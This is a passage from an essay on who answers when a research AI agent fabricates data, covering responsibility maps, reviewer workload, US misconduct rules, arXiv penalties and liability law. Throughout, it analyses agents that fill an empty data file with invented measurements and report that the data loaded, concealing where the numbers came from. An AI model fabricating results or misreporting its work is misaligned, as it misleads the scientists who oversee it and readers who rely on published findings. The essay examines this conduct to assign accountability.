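If "responsible" means culpable, step 2 does not follow from step 1, because culpability depends on what people did and knew. When an earthquake that no engineer could have foreseen destroys a bridge, the victims' families may find it intolerable that nobody is to blame, but that does not show that some engineer was careless.

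Step 4 also needs more support, because the scientist is not the only moral agent involved. In another paper from 2026, Resnik and colleagues imagine an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can bear but fails to allow for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. Resnik and colleagues list several parties who might be responsible, including those who should have reviewed the work, the developers who designed the system and the company that sold it. The argument about misconduct does not rule out holding the equivalent people responsible in the empty-file story.

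The October paper's own conditions for moral responsibility raise a further difficulty. A person must have helped to cause the outcome, be a moral agent and have had a relevant duty. Resnik and colleagues say we might therefore hold a parent responsible when their three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, because the parent should have been supervising. This supports blaming Dora, who submitted her agent's paper unread. But if the parent was watching closely and the child was too quick, the parent should apologise and pay for the plate but not be blamed. Farah is more like that parent, at least in the altered story where she took reasonable care.

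Hosseini and Resnik, two of the three authors, had recently said something closer to this in a paper with Murad. They wrote that people who were untrained, unaware of an agent's limits or unable to verify its results would not be fully responsible for its errors. They concluded that in such cases nobody would be, and urged researchers to take steps to prevent this. They treated the gap as something that could happen, however indefensible it might be.

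The argument works better as advice to assign responsibility in advance. Because a gap would be bad, journals and universities ought to make sure that somebody has a duty to answer for each paper. The scientist is a sensible choice, since they decide whether to submit the paper and agree to be accountable by signing it. They would have to explain and correct the finding, and perhaps pay for some of the damage, but this duty would not make them deserve blame for a fabricated result that they took reasonable care to prevent.

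(Even this much requires a looser idea of accountability than Resnik's group has used. In the paper with the collapsing roof, someone is accountable for an outcome only if they are also responsible for it, which requires causal control. Van de Poel and Sand ask only for a reasonable suspicion of control.)

It also explains the difference between agents and students. When a student fabricates data, the student takes the blame, and the supervisor answers mainly for how they supervised. When an agent does it, nobody takes the blame in the student's place. If the scientist became more culpable as a result, two supervisors who took equal care could deserve different amounts of blame merely because one had a human assistant, which would be strange. But a duty to explain or to pay can reasonably depend on who else is available to do it.

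Judging scientists more strictly when they supervise agents than when they supervise students is fair in one respect. An agent needs closer checking than a trusted student, so a scientist who supervises both lightly is more at fault in the agent's case.

### A responsibility map

Ross King, whose robot Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, thinks it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes a chain of people from the developers of the underlying model to funders, publishers and regulators. He argues that each person's responsibility should depend on their control over the relevant action, whether they knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it, their capacity to prevent the harm, and their formal duties. The table applies these four criteria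 to the empty-file story.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Capacity to prevent | Formal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model | Can test what it does when data are missing | Can retrain it and warn builders | Whatever its contracts and the law require |
| System builder | Wrote the agent's standing instructions | Can study many runs and knows that exports fail | Can make the agent halt at an empty file | Whatever it promised its customers |
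| Deploying institution | Chose the product and set the rules for its use | Can read published warnings | Can require logs, training and a check of raw data | Oversees its researchers |
| Supervising scientist | Supplied the file and submitted the paper | Knows what the measurements should look like | Can open the file | Agreed to be accountable as an author |

These considerations support dividing responsibility among several parties. The scientist had the most control over this paper, but the developer and the builder are better placed to know how often agents invent data. In a reasonable division, the developer and the builder would make fabrication rare, the scientist would catch the remaining cases, and the institution would make sure someone does each job.

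Experts give AI developers a larger share of the responsibility than Resnik and colleagues do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who assigned the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and at most moderate responsibility to users. However, the survey covered broad dangers such as malicious use, and a scientist who signs a paper takes on duties that most users don't have.

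King wants each institution to write a "responsibility map" before it deploys an autonomous system. The map would name the people who may authorise each kind of experiment, monitor it, suspend the system, verify the conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents, and those who are legally and ethically accountable. *What's my role?* (2024) offers a notation for a similar purpose and applies it to the development of an AI system that predicts which other conditions people with diabetes may have. The analysis also shows where uncertainty about how someone performed a task could matter.

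For the laboratory with the empty file, a map might include these duties:

- The developer tests each new model on empty and incomplete files and publishes the results.
- The builder makes the agent halt when a file has no rows, and gives it a way to report missing values.
- The institution buys only agents that keep full logs, and appoints a guarantor who can stop a submission.
- The scientist compares the agent's data with the original export, and the guarantor confirms that this happened.

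The institution can write the first two items but cannot order anyone outside to carry them out. It has to make them conditions of purchase, and a small university may have little bargaining power. The difficulty grows when several institutions share a project. Resnik and colleagues warn that such projects may use AI tools with nobody clearly responsible for overseeing them, which lets researchers say that "the system made that call". Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect agents and people at different institutions to delegate tasks to one another, and want infrastructure that can track accountability and liability among them.

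A map of this kind does not establish who deserves blame. *Deviant Machines* (2026) acknowledges this about its own scheme, which assigns people duties to prevent harm based on their positions, whatever their intentions. Someone's ability to prevent harm is a reason to consider giving them a duty to do so, but it does not prove that they already have one. This also applies to victims who could have protected themselves. Otherwise, a careless builder could always reply that the scientist could have opened the file. The scientist does have a duty to check, but that duty comes from signing the paper rather than from having been able to look.

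Once people have accepted their duties, though, the map changes what they can be blamed for, just as the laboratory's request did with Gita. Without an agreement, it was unclear whether a builder who left out a check for empty files had done wrong or had made an ordinary software omission. If the builder agreed to include the check and then forgot, there is much less doubt that they did wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

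A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

Assigning responsibility in advance could create such people on purpose. Suppose the institution makes Hugo, now a new postdoc, the AI guarantor for 40 projects. He has half an hour for each paper, cannot see the builder's instructions to the agent, and has no power to delay a professor's submission. When a false finding appears, the builder cites its terms of use and the institution produces the form Hugo signed.

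*Meaningful human control* (2021) adopts a principle that would rule this out:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility.

Nobody can measure ability, authority and responsibility on a common scale, but the order is still useful. People should have the skill and information to use whatever authority they hold, and should not carry more responsibility than their authority allows. Hugo answers for papers he cannot stop. If the institution let him stop them but gave him no time to read the logs, his authority would exceed his ability. It could give him both the authority and the time, or it could ask him to answer for less. King likewise says that a human approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene, and that without them the approval creates only an illusion of accountability.

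The scientist in the original story is not in a moral crumple zone, because opening the file took seconds and the paper could not go out without the scientist's agreement. Elish's objection is stronger in the altered story about Farah, where the agent filled 50 blanks in 2,400 rows, and stronger still for anyone who has to review agents' papers in bulk.

Some experimental evidence supports giving guarantors real authority. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the most reliable remedy included a safety lead with power over the whole program, while telling every programming agent that it was responsible was not enough. People may behave differently, but a guarantor who has only a title resembles the agents who were merely told they were responsible.

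### The burden of checking

The automated system FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about 74 a week. A guarantor who worked 40 hours a week and did nothing else would have about 33 minutes for each paper. If every paper received the full day that Farah spent on hers, the laboratory would need about 15 guarantors.

Dozens of people, working part-time, took longer to review most of the system's papers than the system had taken to write all of them. According to *FARS*, the full run produced 166 papers in 417 hours, a little over 17 days. The developers then selected 88 volunteers from 583 applicants, gave them each paper's code, logs and raw output, and asked them to check its claims against these files. Fifty-five volunteers submitted reviews, producing 282 valid reviews of 140 papers over 23 days. The other 26 papers received none.

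Reviewers recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, and 21 of the 282 reviews mentioned fabricated results. Nobody knows how many problems they missed. At least 31 of the 39 papers had a violation recorded by only one reviewer, which may mean others overlooked it, although some papers had only one reviewer.

Checking may also become less reliable as agents improve. King notes that people grow less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs, and that researchers who have never analysed raw data may not recognise a misleading analysis. He cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. Adding a human to the process therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

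Software can take over part of the burden. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a visual tool for overseeing an agent's whole output and evaluates it on 103 FARS papers and their review scores. Such a tool may help a guarantor see patterns across many papers. But the scores came from an automated reviewer, which may miss invented data, so the raw files still need checking even when a paper scores well.

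A simple program that compares the agent's data with the original export would be more useful for this purpose. It would have caught the invented rows and the 50 filled blanks within seconds, leaving the guarantor's 33 minutes for questions that need judgement. Somebody would still have to check that the program ran and compared the right files, so this job belongs on the responsibility map too.

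Where software cannot do the checking, the remaining option is to publish fewer papers. Whoever has a duty to check papers also has to avoid submitting more than they can check. The FARS team did something like this when it put all the completed papers on a public page but submitted only a few to a preprint archive, after people had reviewed those few for accuracy, citations and consistency with the underlying files.

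Checking the work of research agents reduces the savings from using them. Hosseini and colleagues warn that finding and fixing an agent's mistakes may sometimes take more effort than doing the work another way. Each FARS paper cost about $1,120, not counting the time of the people who checked it. A laboratory that checks everything may still save a great deal of time, because a day of careful checking is short compared with the months a study can take by hand.

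## How misconduct and liability rules treat fabrication by a research agent

A laboratory can decide who will answer for its research agent, but if one of its papers turns out to contain invented data, the university, the funder and perhaps a court will apply their own rules. These rules excuse some people whom most of us would blame and do not cover others at all.

### What the American rule requires

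In the United States, the main misconduct rule for biomedical research is 42 CFR Part 93. It covers organisations that apply for or receive money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The current version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has applied in full since January 2026. Institutions investigate allegations against their own researchers, and HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees these investigations.

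The rule counts three things as research misconduct: fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. They can occur at any stage, from a grant proposal to a peer review or a published paper. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification includes changing or leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research. To make a finding of misconduct, an institution must establish three things:

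1. The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
2. The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. The allegation is more likely to be true than not.

Honest error is not misconduct. HHS proposed a definition of "honest error" but dropped it after commenters objected that it did not make the rule clearer.

The 2005 version of the rule left the three states of mind undefined. Under the current version, a person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they go ahead "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". ORI's *State of Mind* (2026), a guidance document for institutions, stresses the word "known". A committee cannot infer recklessness merely because someone departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care.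 Recklessness requires that the person knew there was a risk of fabrication in the particular circumstances.

The rule is therefore narrower than ordinary culpability, which also covers people who did not know of a risk but should have. It is close to the volitionists' view that carelessness alone does not deserve blame. It is slightly tougher than that view because it requires a researcher to have known about the risk, but not to have known that ignoring it was wrong.

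### Fabricated data without misconduct

In the empty-file story, the agent made up the measurements and the scientist only reported them, but that is unlikely to clear the scientist of fabrication. The law firm alert *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* quotes *ORI v. Kreipke*, a 2018 decision under the old rule, in which a judge wrote that an author may be liable just for recklessly permitting fabricated material to appear. NIH (2026), in a notice written with ORI staff, similarly warns that generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way could be fabrication or falsification. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science outside medicine, has gone further. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, its definition of misconduct has since December 2025 expressly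 included misconduct that a person commits through an AI tool.

The outcome therefore depends on what the scientist knew. The table applies the federal rule to the scientist in the original story and to Dora, Emil and Farah, who all published the same invented data.

| What the evidence shows | Can there be a finding of misconduct? |
|---|---|
| The scientist knew that the measurements were invented | Yes, for knowing and perhaps intentional fabrication |
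| Dora knew that agents sometimes invent data and submitted the paper unread | Yes, for recklessness |
| Dora had never heard that agents invent data and submitted the paper unread | No |
| Emil knew that agents sometimes invent data, and read the paper but not the files | Unclear |
| Farah knew the risk and spent a day auditing the logs and code | No |

The rule differs most clearly from moral judgement in the third row. Few people would excuse Dora for submitting a paper she had not read. But if she did not know of the risk, her conduct was negligent rather than reckless, so the institution cannot find misconduct even though the data are fabricated and she published them.

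Emil's case depends on what counts as indifference. He took a precaution, which suggests that he cared whether the paper was accurate. But the precaution was unlikely to expose invented data, and a committee that thought he knew this could decide that he was indifferent despite taking it.

It is also unclear how specific the knowledge must be. Most scientists who used a research agent in late 2026 probably knew that agents sometimes make things up, but far fewer knew that agents invent rows when an export fails. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether John had to foresee Mary's kind of injury. ORI's reference to the particular circumstances seems to favour requiring the more specific knowledge, but it does not settle the question.

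Unfortunately, the rule favors researchers who avoid learning about the risk. ORI suggests that committees look for evidence of a person's state of mind in emails, hard drives and interviews. A warning in Dora's inbox, or a certificate from a training course on research agents, would help prove that she knew of the risk. If she had deleted any warnings unread and skipped the course, misconduct would be harder to prove. An institution can remove most of this advantage by requiring the training before anyone uses an agent.

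A committee could also convict an innocent scientist. ORI lists several signs that someone acted intentionally, including a set of falsifications that all support the same hypothesis. That test is sensible for a human forger, who has to choose each false number. But an agent asked to test a hypothesis can fabricate a column of numbers that support it without the scientist wanting or knowing about it.

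ORI's *Honest Error* (2025) recommends some checks that share this weakness. One is to search a researcher's other papers and grant applications for further problems, since a pattern makes an honest mistake less likely. But a scientist who used the same faulty agent for ten papers might have ten sets of invented data without intending to deceive anyone. Other checks would work better here, such as asking whether the error is scientifically plausible and whether the researcher tried to correct the data. An export with no rows, together with a log in which the agent reports loading 2,400, would largely explain what happened.

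The scientist has good reason to keep these files, because an institution does not have to disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it. But the rule counts missing records as evidence of misconduct only if the researcher deliberately destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Neither condition applies to someone whose agent kept no logs, although HHS notes that institutions may still draw unfavourable conclusions from other facts.

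*The need for prospective integrity standards for the use of generative AI* warns that unintentional fabrication may become more common as researchers use tools that invent information. If so, institutions will see more cases like the one in the third row of the table. Although they cannot make a federal finding of misconduct in such cases, they can still discipline someone like Dora under their own policies, and a journal can still retract her paper.

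### What the Office of Research Integrity advises about AI

ORI published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. In announcing it, ORI told institutions that they don't have to adopt AI policies, but that such policies may help committees decide cases. It also said that AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine produced some text or data, cannot prove misconduct on their own.

ORI's AI guidance creates no new offence, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an analysis by the consulting firm Ankura. Researchers who generate or process data with AI and fail to disclose it, or describe it inaccurately, may face an allegation of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure can help their defence but does not rule out a finding of misconduct. In the empty-file story, the scientist might have disclosed using the agent and still described the data inaccurately,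 because the agent's report concealed where the numbers came from.

Neither ORI nor NIH treats the agent as a possible culprit. NIH's notice concerns researchers who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI tools in ways that depart from accepted practice, and it mentions papers written entirely by agents. This approach agrees with the journals' view that humans must answer for a paper, but it does not make the human guilty whenever the agent errs.

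The first requirement, a significant departure from accepted practice, could become harder to meet as agents spread. If most people in a field stop comparing an agent's data with the original files, a scientist who skips the comparison no longer departs from accepted practice. Policies that require the comparison can have the opposite effect. Ankura points out that funders' policies help determine what counts as accepted practice, and ORI says the same of the agencies it works with. A laboratory whose written rules require someone to compare the data with the export gives a committee evidence of what careful people there do and evidence that its staff knew the reason for the comparison.

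Even a willing committee may be unable to establish what happened, because prompts and outputs may be scattered across personal devices, browser sessions and other companies' servers. Ankura notes that ORI does not specify which of these records researchers should keep. If the records are gone, the institution, which has the burden of proof, cannot tell whether Dora or her agent invented the rows.

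### When an invented citation counts as data

Language models invent references as well as measurements. For years, most experts regarded this as poor scholarship and no more. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, write that they once held this view but have changed their minds. They now think an invented citation can amount to misconduct under the federal rule if three conditions hold:

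1. The researcher used an AI tool that cited works that do not exist.
2. The citations function as data, because they directly support the paper's findings.
3. The researcher was indifferent to the risk, because they did not check what the tool produced.

The second condition rests on a definition from the US Office of Management and Budget, which describes research data as recorded factual material that scientists accept as necessary to validate findings. Most citations do not fit this definition, because they give credit, supply background or justify a method, and the results would stand without them. But in some studies, researchers study the publications themselves. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of a drug's side effects which finds that 5 out of 100 articles mention a certain reaction. If none of those five articles exists, the finding is as baseless as one drawn from invented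 measurements. The same would be true of a study that measured growth in the number of authors per article, if some of the articles were invented.

They do not extend the argument to other bad citations. A wrong year is a minor error, and citing a real book that does not support the claim is more serious but still not fabrication.

Resnik and Hosseini consider the objection that this stretches a definition written more than two decades ago, when nobody was thinking about AI-invented citations. They reply that it applies the existing rationale to a new situation. The reply is convincing for the second condition, because whether something serves as evidence in a study does not depend on who or what made it up. ORI seems to agree. According to Ankura, ORI's August guidance also treats invented references as possible fabrication when they form part of the data, as in a literature review, and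 otherwise places them outside the definition. NIH's notice in May had been less precise. It warned that presenting non-existent references as real could be data fabrication, but did not specify when a reference is data.

The third condition is more doubtful. Resnik and Hosseini argue that AI tools are well known to invent facts and citations, so anyone who publishes their output without checking it shows indifference to the risk. They think the same applies to invented data. But the federal rule requires that the particular researcher knew of the risk, and a researcher can be unaware of a well-known risk. ORI made this explicit two months after their paper appeared.

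For citations, the difference hardly matters in practice. By 2026, almost every scientist who uses chatbots for writing has probably heard that they make up references. Far fewer have heard that a research agent may fill an empty file with invented data. The argument from recklessness is therefore stronger for invented references than for invented measurements, which usually do more damage. A careless author could be guilty of misconduct for citing five invented articles in a review but not for reporting a trial with 2,400 invented patients.

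Not checking is also different from not caring. A scientist may skip a check because a colleague promised to do it, or because the builder advertised that its agent verifies every source. That trust was perhaps unwise, but the scientist is not obviously indifferent.

### How often invented citations appear

An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 shows how many cases such an argument might cover. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They took the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and looked for each in PubMed and three other databases (Practical Neurology, *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, 2026). They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such publication anywhere, and as an ordinary error if the publication was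 real but the identifier was wrong.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Review articles, in which Resnik and Hosseini think citations can be data, had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, but the researchers could not determine the cause. Some of the references may come from paper mills, which sell fake papers, or from people who invented them on purpose. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked how many of the references they flagged were fabricated but not how many fabrications they missed, and they left out every reference without a PubMed identifier.

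The University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers and had acted on only about 45. In one paper the team examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care.

The misconduct process could not deal with so many cases. An initial inquiry can take up to 90 days, and a full investigation follows. ORI usually issues about ten findings a year, but it had issued only two with two weeks left in 2025. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* also reports staff cuts and turnover among ORI's leaders. Resnik and Hosseini foresaw that their view might overwhelm institutions. They reply that only citations that serve as data would qualify,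 and that they are not calling for audits of old papers. They hope the threat of a finding will make researchers more careful, but a threat that institutions carry out a few times a year may not have much effect.

### Penalties that need no proof of intent

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a penalty for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI tool's output (statement reproduced in FlowingData 2026). Offenders may not post anything for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before arXiv will take it. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also explained it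 in an interview with *Nature*.

The evidence can be an invented reference, a comment that the model left in the text, or placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results. Nobody has to show what the authors knew or intended. Dietterich reasons that if they did not check the output, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper. The policy is still based on fault, but because the fault is failing to check, it could apply to the version of Dora who had never heard of invented data, whom the federal rule excuses.

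However, the arXiv policy would not apply to her over the empty file, because the paper contained no imaginary references or stray comments, and its numbers looked like real results. One example of a telltale comment is an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A careless user may therefore lose a year's access to arXiv if the agent leaves such a note, which is honest about the missing data, but not if the agent invents the numbers. The policy detects people who did not read their papers, which is worth doing, but it does not protect against fabrication that looks plausible.

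Many researchers object that the penalty is too strict. According to Particle News, they say that it is difficult to verify every citation across languages and specialties, and that honest people make mistakes. The first objection seems weak. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 51 references each, so an author who spent a minute looking up each one could confirm in under an hour that they all exist. Checking that each source supports the claim takes much longer, but arXiv's examples do not include that sort of error. Honest mistakes also tend to look different from fabricated references. Someone who copies a reference carelessly gets a name or a date wrong, and Resnik and Hosseini suspect that, without AI, people very rarely cite a work that does not exist.

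The objection is stronger against the size of the penalty. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. A one-year ban is long for a doctoral student in a field where everyone reads preprints, and Dietterich's announcement gives no end date for the restriction that follows. The penalty could also fall on a co-author who wrote a different part of the paper and had no reason to doubt the rest. Resnik and Hosseini think sanctions should depend on the nature, degree and frequency of the offence. A warning for a single invented reference, with a ban for several or for a second offence, would fit that principle better.

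Defenders of the ban can answer that arXiv is only withdrawing a service, not declaring anyone guilty of misconduct, and that it lacks the resources to investigate every author's state of mind. A heavy penalty may well also deter people when the chance of detection is low, but it is unfair to the few who get caught. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that integrity experts approve of the ban but doubt that anyone can police it at scale. If they are right, one author will be banned for a year over a fabricated reference while hundreds of others who did the same thing go unpunished.

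Limits on the number of submissions avoid this problem because they apply to everyone and don't require accusing anyone. Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv had begun to restrict how often authors may submit, after submissions doubled in two years and moderators struggled to keep up. NIH likewise accepts no more than six grant applications a year that name the same principal investigator, partly because AI has made applications so easy to write. Such limits put a small burden on careful people and encourage authors to submit no more than they can check.

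### The people these rules miss

Misconduct rules apply to people who do research. The federal rule's definition of recklessness covers someone who proposes, performs or reviews research, or reports its results. A company does none of these things by selling research agents. The National Science Foundation's wording about AI tools also concerns the person who uses the tool to commit misconduct, not the company that made it.

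A committee that can find a reckless scientist guilty of misconduct has no power over an equally reckless builder that sells a research agent knowing that it invents data. The scientist, who knew much less, is the only person who can face an allegation. The misconduct rule doesn't cover the institution's choice of product either, because the institution's duties under it concern how it prevents and handles misconduct by its researchers.

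The rule does not even cover all scientists. It excludes those at a company that funds its own drug research and takes no federal money, although patients may rely on the company's results just as much. A finding of misconduct also does not compensate anyone. Someone would normally have to go to court to make a developer or a builder pay for invented data.

### What liability law would add

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously to escape liability. This rules out the simplest version of Matthias's argument, in which the machine's independence is the excuse. The law covers the developer, the builder, the institution and the scientist.

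But AB 316 does not make any of them liable. A plaintiff must still prove everything an ordinary lawsuit requires, and defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Defendants can therefore still use the better version of Matthias's argument, that careful people could not have predicted this kind of failure, and the builder can still reply that the scientist should have opened the file.

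A liability claim also requires a harm for which courts award damages. A false finding in a journal injures nobody by itself. A researcher who wasted a year on it has lost time and money, but American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness unless the parties had a contract or other special relationship. A patient hurt in a trial that relied on the paper has a more familiar kind of claim, although the scientist, the journal and the trial's designers all made decisions between the agent's output and the injury.

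The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so someone could bring a claim against the model developer as well as the agent's builder. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

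A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Unlike under the American misconduct rule, the manufacturer's own ignorance does not help it. A builder could hardly use this defence for the empty file today, though it might succeed if an agent failed in an entirely new way.

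The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so the university that paid for the wasted year gets nothing, and neither does the researcher who lost it. An injured patient could sue, but the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The agent's builder could argue that a false paper is like that column, bad information that somebody chose to follow. The patient could reply that the defect was in the software that produced the paper. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

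A US bill called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its wording fits fabricated data poorly and seems better suited to an agent that breaks into someone else's computers. An agent that fabricates data first misleads its own user, who is not a third party. The people harmed later are third parties, but the agent did nothing to them directly, and a human published the paper.

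A contract may be more useful than any of these laws to the institution that bought the agent. If the builder promised that the agent would stop if it found a file empty, the institution can sue for breach of contract without proving recklessness, a defect or a bodily injury. But a builder's standard terms often exclude such claims, so the institution has to negotiate the promise before it buys. The researcher who wasted a year on the false finding has no contract with anyone involved and would probably get only a retraction and an explanation.
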